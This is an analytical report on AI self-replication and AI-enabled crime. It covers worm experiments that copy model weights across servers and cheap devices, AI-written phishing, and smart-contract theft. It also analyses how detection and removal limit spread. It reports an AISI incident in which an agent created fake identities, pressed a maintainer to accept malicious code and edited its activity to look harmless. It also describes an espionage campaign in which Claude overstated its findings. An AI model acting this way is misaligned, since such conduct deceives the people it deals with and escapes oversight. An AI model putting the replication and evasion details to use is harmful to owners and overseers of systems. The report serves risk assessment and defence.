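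In a real company, the worm would spend much of its time on machines it could not enter, so the 62% figure does not predict how the worm would do there. But a worm does not need every machine to be weak, and the National Audit Office's findings on WannaCry show that large organisations can leave many machines unpatched. The experiment did not vary the share of weak machines, so it cannot show how rare they must be to stop the worm from spreading.

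Agee also expected basic monitoring to detect the worm scanning the network and repeating failed attacks. Guan and colleagues agree that their prototype is easy to detect, and say they deliberately gave it no means of hiding. A real attacker might add some, but nobody has tested whether a worm that makes hundreds of model requests for each target could stay hidden on a monitored network.

Critics of the Palisade test focused on the model's size. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network", according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Experts told Live Science that moving that much data around a monitored company would probably look suspicious. Watkins also saw the break-in as a series of fairly standard steps and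 worried more about criminals using agents to speed up attacks they already carry out.

Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine in organisations that work with AI, and that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make. Their argument is strongest where such a worm could most easily find a graphics processor. In an ordinary office, a 119-gigabyte transfer to a web server should be much easier to notice, but the server is also less likely to be able to run the model.

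They also say their main contribution was the copying that follows a break-in, so the simple flaws matter less than they might seem. That is a fair defence of the installation results, which do not depend on how the agent got in. But the overall success rates are still poor estimates for real servers, because a harder break-in would lower the share of attacks that reach each later stage.

Some press coverage made the Toronto worm sound more capable than it was. Its model needed a graphics processor of the kind found in data centres and expensive workstations, but Live Science wrote that it could run on "normal computers". An infected camera can only pass requests to a machine that runs the model, although Tom Vazdar, a professor at the Open Institute of Technology, told the same outlet that the camera becomes "a thinking node in the attack network".

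Even the more sceptical experts did not dismiss the work. Agee thought it important that an agent could adapt to different targets, and Watkins called the Palisade results a warning about where existing threats were heading. David Lie, the Toronto professor who was not on the research team, called the worm a "wake-up call" in Scientific American. He added that the same technology could help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them.

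## Running a model on cheap household devices

The worms in the Palisade and Toronto experiments needed at least one victim with a data-centre graphics processor, which few homes or ordinary offices have. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be "months away" from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

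The study had two main experiments. A 26-billion-parameter model ran on very cheap hardware in one, and agents spread between simulated devices in the other, but no model did both.

### A model split across 15 TV boxes

The researchers ran a version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 on a network of 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. They bought the boxes for about $55 each, roughly $825 in all. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so each ran one piece of it.

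A language model can be split across several devices because it produces each token through a long series of calculations, and different devices can do different parts. In a common arrangement, each device stores part of the weights in memory, does its calculations and sends the result to the next device. When the last device finishes, the group has produced one token and starts on the next. No device has to hold the whole model in memory, but the processors are still slow, and exchanging results takes additional time.

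The 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token step, enough for a short plan and a command, would take 21 minutes. The Toronto worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If a worm on TV boxes needed 300 steps of 500 tokens, each target would take more than four days. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days, which is roughly consistent with this speed.

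Another model of the same size might have been even slower. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) gives the model's full name as Gemma4-26B-A4B. The "A4B" means that it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token. All 26 billion still have to be in memory, but the processors do much less work than if the model used all of them for each token.

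A split model would also be fragile in real homes. If someone unplugs one box, the others cannot produce text until another device takes over its piece of the model. Boxes in different homes would have to exchange results over household internet connections, which would probably slow them further. To make an independent copy of itself, the worm would have to capture a whole new group of boxes. The Toronto worm avoided these problems by having its weak devices send their requests to stronger machines.

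The researchers owned the boxes and set up the model themselves, so the experiment shows that such hardware can run a model of this size, but not that malware could install one there.

### Spread across eight simulated devices

The second experiment used emulators, programs that imitate Android devices, instead of TV boxes. The researchers ran one on each of eight cloud machines behind a firewall, then placed a worm on one machine and tasked it with spreading to the others. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) lists the four stages: find another device, gain the ability to run code on it, set up the software a model needs, and continue from there.

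Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every stage. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

The machines were very easy to get into. Each had an open debugging port, which developers use to control a device, and the port accepted commands without a login. An agent that found a machine could take control of it without an exploit, whereas Palisade's agents had to find and use a flaw. Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on how often such an attack would succeed in the real world.

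GLM-5.2 was also too large to run on the machines it was spreading to, so it directed the copying from a separate server, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Any model the worm set up on a simulated device must therefore have been smaller. Palisade's test with Claude Opus 4.6 had the same limitation, since a strong model did the work and left a weaker one behind.

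The worm that Zhou and Freeman tested depended on a central server. Switching it off would have left the infected machines without the model that planned the spread. Zhou and Freeman warn that defenders would struggle to stop a worm of this kind because it would have no central point to disable, but that would be true if every copy ran its own capable model.

### Why no model was both capable enough and small enough

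Developers often shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, a common choice, the weights take up half a gigabyte per billion parameters, and the model also needs some working memory. Even a model with 9 billion parameters is therefore too large for a single TV box with 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Memory needed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | up to 1.3 GB | Passed six of eight simple checks on a 4 GB board |
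| Gemma 3, 4 billion | about 3.6 GB | Did not fit beside the board's normal work |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | at least 4.5 GB | Started inference on 8 of 9 types of hardware |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | at least 13 GB | Ran across 15 TV boxes |
| GLM-5.2 | more than the simulated devices had | Reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials |

The figures for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are calculated from their sizes at 4 bits per parameter. Those for the two Gemma 3 models come from *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). Saxton tried them eight days after Anthropic published its study, on a cheap single-board computer that already controlled part of his house. The smallest model wrote about 13 tokens per second, more than 30 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes, and the board kept doing its normal job, so an owner might not notice a model that small.

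But the model was not a dependable agent. Saxton gave it a list of three devices to control and told it to refuse requests for anything else. When he asked for the garage light, which was not on the list and did not exist, the model produced a command to switch it on. It also failed to follow an instruction about the format of its answers. This was one evening's test with six prompts, so it gives only a rough idea of what such models can do. Still, an agent trying to spread would waste time if it sent commands to machines that did not exist.

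The larger models in Anthropic's study made fewer basic mistakes, but a worm has to complete several stages in a row. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but failed to combine them. Moderate error rates are enough to cause this. A model that succeeds at each of four stages 80% of the time will get through all four in 41% of attempts, and one that succeeds 50% of the time will do so in 6%. An agent can retry a failed step, but every retry is slow at 0.39 tokens per second.

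Small models did best at getting inference running on unfamiliar hardware. They also improved when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that the first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time and the best later generation 84%, though only the notes had changed. This suggests that testing a single copy can underestimate what a series of copies could do, at least when they meet similar devices.

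Nolan writes that some of the most capable models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, the weights alone would fill the memory of more than 600 TV boxes. Jeff Watkins, the consultant who criticised the Palisade test, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources.

### The projection for the end of 2026

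Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved and extrapolated the trend. If it continues, a small model should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate and say only that small models able to spread with their own weights "may be possible soon after".

A model that matched GLM-5.2 could complete the simplified test, which has open ports, but not necessarily break into secured devices. A model with 30 billion parameters would also need at least 15 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so a worm would still have to split it across several cheap boxes and accept the slow speed, or find better hardware.

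The projection's deadline had not arrived by early December 2026. The best test of the projection would be to repeat the second experiment with a newer small model running on the devices themselves. Saxton ran his test after the study, but it provides little evidence about the projection because his model was far smaller than those in the projection.

Palisade's results from May suggest that the gap may already have been narrower than Anthropic's test implied. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, sometimes completed the whole sequence from break-in to working copy. Red Code does not list it among the models that Zhou and Freeman tested. However, Palisade's targets had data-centre graphics processors, so installation was different and probably easier. Nobody has shown a model of this size doing the same on household devices.

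Progress in large open-weight models has limited bearing on the projection. In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected his company to have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. Attackers with their own servers could use such a model, but GLM-5.2 is already too large for cheap household devices.

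Better household hardware could also close the gap. Technology companies are racing to build AI into phones, laptops, cars and household devices, according to AFP's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). Devices made to run a model for their owner will need more memory and faster processors, which would also make them more useful to a worm. The projection covers only improvements in the models, so better hardware could matter even if the projection is wrong.

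### What the critics' objections affect

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not show its headline claim to be true. He objected that the researchers had left access to the target machines open, told the agents to spread, and used their own testing software to launch the agents.

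The open access makes the four-in-five success rate less convincing, because it removed most of the work from the second of the four stages. The researchers had already acknowledged this by calling the result an upper bound. This problem does not affect the TV-box experiment, which involved no break-in, or the finding that a 9-billion-parameter model could start inference on most of the hardware it encountered.

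The model was instructed to spread, so the experiment, like the Toronto one, tested whether it could spread, not whether it would without being told. This weakens the experiment as evidence about models escaping human control, which is part of how Zhou and Freeman present it. It matters little for malware, because a malware author would give the same instruction.

Kurtzer's point about the testing software is harder to assess. If the software only started the first agent, it did what an attacker would do to release a worm. If it also launched an agent on each new machine, the worm did not complete the last stage by itself. Either way, the directing model stayed on its server, so the infected machines were not true replicas. Kurtzer was therefore right that the experiment did not demonstrate full self-replication, and Zhou and Freeman themselves wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

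The Dispute Index reports that he also saw no hacking and no agency in the experiments. The point about hacking is fair, since an agent does not have to break into a machine that accepts anyone's commands. The point about agency is less convincing, because smaller models failed at the task that GLM-5.2 completed, which would be hard to explain if the testing software had done the important work.

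Varun Chandrasekaran, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, was less critical. According to Arntz, he found the results consistent with related research but cautioned that nobody had independently verified them. That caution applies to both experiments, especially to the four-in-five result, because it comes from so few trials. The TV-box result needs less verification because it depends mostly on known facts about memory and processing speed.

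Chandrasekaran also thought that people using AI to improve their attacks were a bigger threat at present than AI systems going rogue. This is a judgement about priorities and doesn't dispute the technical findings. Criminals who want to use household devices don't have to wait for small models to improve, because attackers have been taking over such devices with ordinary malware for years.

### Mirai and BADBOX 2.0

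The Mirai malware, which appeared in 2016, spread by trying a built-in list of factory-set usernames and passwords. It did not need an AI model because so many devices had the same few passwords. Mirai and its descendants have taken over routers, security cameras and digital video recorders. Attackers control these devices together as botnets, which they have mainly used to overwhelm websites and other services with traffic.

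BADBOX 2.0 infected cheap Android devices, including TV boxes like those in Anthropic's first experiment. Some already contained the malware when their owners bought them, so the attackers did not have to break in. Among other things, the attackers sold access to the victims' internet connections, which let customers send traffic that appeared to come from an ordinary home.

The open port in Anthropic's test seems less artificial than it would on a company server, because attackers built these botnets from many household devices that were almost as easy to enter. As Arntz points out, though, the botnets are not evidence that a model could spread across such devices.

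A model would currently add little for many criminals. One infected camera can immediately send unwanted traffic or relay someone else's connection, using little memory. A model split across many devices needs them to stay connected, and it runs very slowly. Its main advantage would be on unfamiliar devices, where Mirai's fixed list of default logins fails and a model might work out another way in. Anthropic's second experiment did not test that ability, because the way into every machine was already open.

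## Longer plans: phishing, deception and theft of money

To make a profit for its author, a worm that has infected many machines still has to take something valuable and turn it into money the author can spend. Malware meant to keep running without its author also needs an income or a supply of stolen access, because servers and hosted models cost money and providers close accounts. In both cases, the malware has to get past victims who may become suspicious, and banks and hosting companies that check their customers.

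A criminal can do the hardest parts in person, such as opening accounts before releasing the malware and collecting the money afterwards, but an agent acting alone has to do everything. Researchers have mostly tested the steps separately, which can overstate an agent's chance of completing a whole plan because errors accumulate over many steps.

### How often people click

In a phishing message, the attacker poses as a trustworthy sender so that the reader will click a link or hand over a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, which used to require someone to research each target.

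Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that did this automatically for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). It searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, then composed and sent an email. The 101 volunteers, recruited around universities, expected marketing emails and did not know that the study was about phishing. The researchers split them into four groups of about 25. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for one written by human experts, 54% for the AI's emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. Studies from the year before had found that AI needed human help to match experts.

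The groups were so small that a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different one for each person. A journal published the trial in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same click rates, so the later date does not make it a test of newer models.

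A much larger experiment produced lower figures. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by a model, and 24.2% for emails personalised by people. The gain from AI personalisation was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic emails. This suggests that the personal details raised the click rate and that fluent writing alone adds little.

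The tool started with only an email address and found usable public information for 3,310 people, fewer than half of those it searched for. People with a low to medium amount of information online clicked most often, so a small public profile didn't protect them. The study reports a cost of about $0.03 per email, but its total of $150 for the 3,310 people comes to closer to $0.05 each.

In another 2026 study, from Brigham Young University (BYU), AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*. Participants asked whether a person or an AI had written a message were right 52% of the time, little better than guessing.

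| Study | Generic phishing | AI-written spear phishing | Human-written spear phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| BYU study reported by KSL, 2026 | not given | 28% | 21% |

The rates in different rows are not comparable, because the recipients and the messages differed. Both studies that included generic messages for comparison found that AI-tailored ones had a much higher click rate. It is not yet clear whether AI writes better spear phishing than a skilled person, but this may not matter to an attacker, because AI is so much cheaper. At 3 to 5 cents per email and a 10% click rate, a click costs 30 to 50 cents, and no person could research and write thousands of individual emails at that price.

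Older people lose large sums to online fraud, so *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. Twelve clicked a link in at least one email. The paper calls these people "compromised", but they had only opened a link. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether human-written emails would have done better or worse. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

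These experiments measure what careful researchers can achieve, but many criminals take less care, and real campaigns are often less polished. Proofpoint, an email security company, wrote in *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, published in December, that despite the hype about AI-written scams, "the reality is much sloppier". Proofpoint sells protection against such emails, so it has no obvious reason to play them down.

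### What happens after a click

Most people who click do not go on to give away a password. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that one organisation sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. About 12.5% led to a click. In the campaigns that asked for a login, only 3% of emails obtained one. These emails predate modern language models, so the figures do not measure how well AI performs at phishing.

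If the same proportion dropped out after the AI-personalised emails in the 7,700-person study, about 2.4% of recipients would hand over a login, or roughly 80 logins from 3,310 emails, for $150. This estimate is rough, but an attacker may need only one login. A second login factor, such as a code on the owner's phone, can still stop an attacker who has only the password.

Staff in the same organisation also reported 5.6% of the emails. At that rate, a mailing to a thousand people would produce about 56 reports, and one report can be enough to warn the security team. Tailored emails may weaken this protection. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), more personal messages made participants more likely to say they would click, and made those who would not click less likely to say they would report the message. The participants knew the messages were simulated, so their answers may not match what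 they would do at work.

In the same study, participants often distrusted AI-written emails that asked them to check a password or send a document, even when the emails looked professional. They also noticed when an email made a request that would normally come by telephone or on an internal website. A model can find someone's job title online, but workplace habits like these are rarely public. A hijacked email assistant may make fewer of these mistakes because it can already read its owner's correspondence.

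### Building trust over a week

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim over weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI agent could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 people texted with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the agent more.

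The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers accept that experienced scammers might do better. The two partners recommended different apps, which could explain part of the gap. Participants had also agreed to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The trial is good evidence that an agent can keep up a believable friendship for a week, but installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money.

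Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations tested, probably because a friendly chat looks harmless until the scammer asks for money.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of whom had been trafficked. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding and befriending targets. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate messages and draft replies. None described a fully automated scam. They named cost as the main barrier, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. If model prices fall, that barrier could disappear even if the models don't improve.

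### The fake accounts in a UK government test

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive strangers during a hacking exercise that was not meant to test persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, was running the exercise on a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

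In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent files and messages directly to other people.

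None of this worked. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the incident is evidence of propensity as well as capability. The conditions were unusual, though, because faulty instructions in several runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. It also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI could not be sure when the agent believed it was dealing with real people. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*), so criminals could not easily have used it.

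In this incident, the agent could create identities and keep a false story going, but it could not persuade a careful stranger to act on it. One refusal is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and malware could approach many projects until a less careful maintainer agreed. AISI warned that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

Fake identities can also outlast the agent that makes them. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts. Removing an infected machine would not remove accounts like these. GitHub, where most of this happened, had to work with AISI to remove the accounts.

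### What people still decided in an espionage campaign

Some attackers stay involved even when they have a capable agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data.

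The human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins, and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Each took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The reviews were useful because Claude's reports were unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have logins that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. An agent can easily catch some of these errors without help, for example by testing a login. Judging whether a stolen document is worth anything is harder, and an agent that gets this wrong may spend days on a document nobody would buy.

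Anthropic's account is better evidence of how the attackers chose to divide the work than of the most an agent could do. It does not show that Claude couldn't have made the decisions that people made, because a spy agency has good reasons to choose its targets itself even if its agent has excellent judgement. The campaign also took place in 2025, and newer models may make things up less often.

The attackers persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to be security testers, and each small task looked legitimate by itself. But the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. Malware that relies on a hosted model for a plan lasting weeks would also risk being detected and having its accounts banned.

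### Stealing from smart contracts

Theft may be easier for an agent when there is nobody to deceive. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. If the code has a flaw, the agent may be able to take the money directly. It can also tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working on a research programme with Anthropic, used simulated copies of blockchains to test ten models on 405 smart contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together the models produced working exploits for 207 of the contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of the models could have read about those thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. On these, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet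 4.5 and GPT-5 together took up to $4.6 million in simulated funds.

The $4.6 million is not an estimate of profit. Real thieves had already exploited each contract, so the agents did not have to search for a target worth attacking. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the value. The simulation also froze time, so no owner could react and no rival could take the money first. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which few real thieves could match, though some exploits may need far less.

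A second test came closer to measuring profit. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently created contracts that had no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which leaves $218 before other expenses.

Simulated gains can easily disappear on the real blockchain. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October 2025, but it would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to its owners. A real attacker found the smaller flaw four days after the agents did and stole about $1,000. An agent that acted immediately might have collected the full amount, but it would have been competing with thieves and rescuers.

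Profits could have grown since then. The amount agents stole from recent contracts in simulation doubled about every 1.3 months during 2025, and newer models needed far fewer tokens for each successful exploit. Xiao and colleagues expected the doubling to slow eventually. Developers can also use the same agents to check a contract before releasing it, which would leave fewer flaws to exploit.

### Opening accounts and passing identity checks

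To rent a server or open a bank account, an agent has to sign up as a customer. *RepliBench* tested many of the steps involved in 2025, mostly with simulated versions of the services. Models were good at using the websites of computing providers and at making cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, in which a company asks for a photograph of the customer and an official document. Banks call this a "know your customer" check, and the law requires many financial companies to carry one out.

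The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on nine at their hardest settings. These scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. That is reasonable for work an agent can repeat in private, such as setting up software, but too generous for an identity check, because a bank can block an applicant who keeps sending doubtful documents.

AISI, which created the tests, expected the identity-check result to become outdated as image generation improved, and this seems to have begun. AISI's later report on AI trends found growing success at passing identity checks in controlled environments, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI says progress on self-replication skills is limited to "controlled, simplified environments". It is therefore no longer safe to assume that agents fail identity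 checks completely, as they did in 2025, but neither source reports an agent passing a real bank's checks.

Malware can also use an existing account. A hijacked agent with access to its owner's money does not face the identity check, because the owner has already passed it. The letssendit skill on OpenClaw's marketplace relied on this kind of access to have agents pay into its publisher's wallet.

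The bank may still stop an unusual payment. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told them that he had nearly lost money in a real scam shortly before. The scammer had succeeded at every step that involved him, but his bank declined the transaction.

### The difficulty of spending stolen money

Stolen cryptocurrency can be hard to convert into ordinary currency. Most blockchains record transfers publicly, so investigators can often follow the funds, and an exchange may freeze them or ask who the customer is.

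Organised criminals often succeed in laundering stolen money. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through accounts linked to scams in four years, and that police catch fewer than 0.05% of those responsible. But these operations have specialists and contacts, and the insiders considered the final stages too important to automate. A simulated theft ends when the balance goes up, while a real thief still has to launder the money. Neither the smart-contract study nor *RepliBench* tested whether an agent could do that.

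An agent that only has to keep itself running has an easier task than a criminal who needs cash, because it can pay in cryptocurrency if a hosting company accepts it. It may not need money at all if it can steal access to a model. GajShield, a security company, describes attackers who stole an account key and used up a six-figure sum in AI credits. The key belonged to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But an agent that depended on stolen keys would have to keep finding new ones as their owners cancelled them.

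### Could crime pay for a growing population of agents?

METR argued in 2024 that criminal income could support what it called rogue replication. Agents would earn money through crime and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves, which would do the same. If nothing interrupted this cycle, the number of agents could grow without human help.

For the population to grow, each agent has to pay its own costs and fund more than one new agent before someone shuts it down. Suppose an agent earns $100 a day, costs $60 a day to run, and needs $400 to set up a copy. Its $40 daily profit pays for one copy every ten days. If providers close each agent's accounts after a week, none can fund a copy and the population dies out. If an agent survives for a month, it can fund three copies. Faster detection can therefore end the growth even when the crime is profitable.

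The amount of money available strongly supports METR's argument. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. One per cent of that, $49 million, would rent about 2,800 data-centre graphics processors for a year at $2 an hour each. The low cost of AI-written phishing also supports the argument, since sending the emails would use up very little of the income.

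The smart-contract results are less encouraging for such agents. GPT-5's surplus of $218 would rent one of those processors for four or five days. The agent could not earn the same again the next day, because it had already found the flaws it could, and the 2,849 contracts had taken six months to accumulate. A second copy searching the same contracts would double the costs and add little income. More capable models could find more flaws, but a growing number of copies would still have to share a limited supply.

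Fraud against people offers a much larger supply of victims, but the available measurements show only how many people click on a link or install an app, not how much money an agent could collect and keep. An agent might also spend weeks building trust with a victim before it received any money, and it would have to pay for inference throughout.

METR was probably right that a lack of available criminal income would not stop such a population. No one has yet tested whether agents could keep accounts and money long enough to reinvest. A criminal group could avoid much of that problem by having people handle the identity checks and the money while agents do the rest. Its income could then pay for more agents, but their number would depend on people, who can make mistakes, fall out with each other or be arrested.

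## What slows or stops the spread

Like injected text, other malware keeps spreading only if each infection causes, on average, more than one new infection before someone removes it. Owners who clean their machines quickly can therefore stop a worm whose attacks often succeed, but one whose attacks usually fail can still spread if it has weeks to repeat them.

### The basic condition

Epidemiologists call the average number of new infections caused by each infected person the reproduction number, *R*. For a worm, it is:

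*R* = attempts per day × success per attempt × days before removal

Suppose each machine infected with a worm attacks two others a day, 10% of the attacks succeed, and the worm stays on each machine for ten days. Each infected machine then infects two others on average (*R* = 2), and the outbreak grows. If owners removed the worm after four days, *R* would be 0.8 and the outbreak would die out.

An attempt is one attack on a machine the worm has not yet infected. The number of attempts per day depends on how fast the model produces text, how long the malware takes to copy, and how many machines the worm can reach. An attempt succeeds only if it leaves a working replica. Model errors, refusals and unsuitable hardware all lower the success rate. Removal can mean cleaning the machine, disconnecting it, or closing the account the worm uses to access a hosted model. It tends to happen sooner when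 the worm's activity is easy to see.

*R* is an average, so an outbreak can die out by chance while few machines are infected. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, treats early spread as a branching process, in which each infected agent has a fixed number of contacts and the same chance of infecting each one. With five contacts and a 30% chance, *R* is 1.5, yet about a third of outbreaks that start from a single agent would die out. The calculation applies only to the early phase, because later attempts increasingly reach agents that are already infected.

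Wide reach can make up for a low success rate. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that a tenfold drop in that rate makes no difference if each infected agent can contact ten times as many others. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in its comparison would pass the threshold once the forum had more than ten agents.

Some agents can also infect far more others than the average. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated an infection that spread through material agents shared, and found that agents infected early passed it to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model, but one agent infected 19. These estimates come from only three runs per model. If spread is this uneven, though, checking what the most widely read agents share would prevent more infections than checking the same number of agents chosen at random.

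How long an agent stays infected can affect *R* as much as any feature of the attack. For AgentWorm, Zhang and colleagues calculated an *R* of 21 to 32, assuming that owners cleaned 5% of infected agents in each cycle of contact. Under the same model, cleaning half of them per cycle would reduce *R* to about 1.6 to 2.4. To end the outbreak, owners would have to clean roughly two-thirds to four-fifths per cycle.

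These figures do not describe AI-driven malware in general. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that *R* must be estimated separately for each deployment, because testing a single step cannot show the effects of limited capacity, repeated contacts or failures with a shared cause.

### Reliability over three hops

In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of attempts over three successive hops, excluding refusals. With one attempt at each hop, the chance of completing all three is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about 0.1%.

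Retrying makes the worm much more likely to spread. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 88% at the first hop, 61% at the second and 46% at the third, which gives about 25% for the whole chain. But each attempt could also be noticed. If each has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, ten attempts go unnoticed only 35% of the time. If the worm stops trying at each hop once it succeeds, and any alarm ends the attack, its chance of completing three hops falls from 25% to about 7%.

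The calculation treats attempts as independent, which overstates the worm's chance of success. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which may be why retrying rarely worked on the two most resistant Toronto machines. Retrying helps more when failures come from random slips than when the model does not understand the target.

The 9% and 6% also reflect some help from the researchers, whose software started most of the later attacks. In a stricter version, the agent had to launch the next attack itself once its copy was working. Air and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

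### The time needed to copy a model

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 16 bits (two bytes). That is 432 gigabits, which would take 72 minutes to transfer at 100 megabits per second.

| Model file | At 20 megabits per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits each (13.5 GB) | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
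| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits each (54 GB) | 6 hours | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B as Palisade copied it (119 GB) | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |

Palisade's three-hop chain across four countries used a model of this size and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Three 54-gigabyte transfers at 100 megabits per second would have taken 3 hours and 36 minutes, so the rented servers must have had faster connections or used a smaller file. Many homes and small offices upload data much more slowly than they download it, so copying the model from one of them could take most of a working day.

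Transfer time is a much bigger obstacle for the largest models. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters would take more than nine days to copy at 100 megabits per second, even if the attacker had the weights and the target had room to store them.

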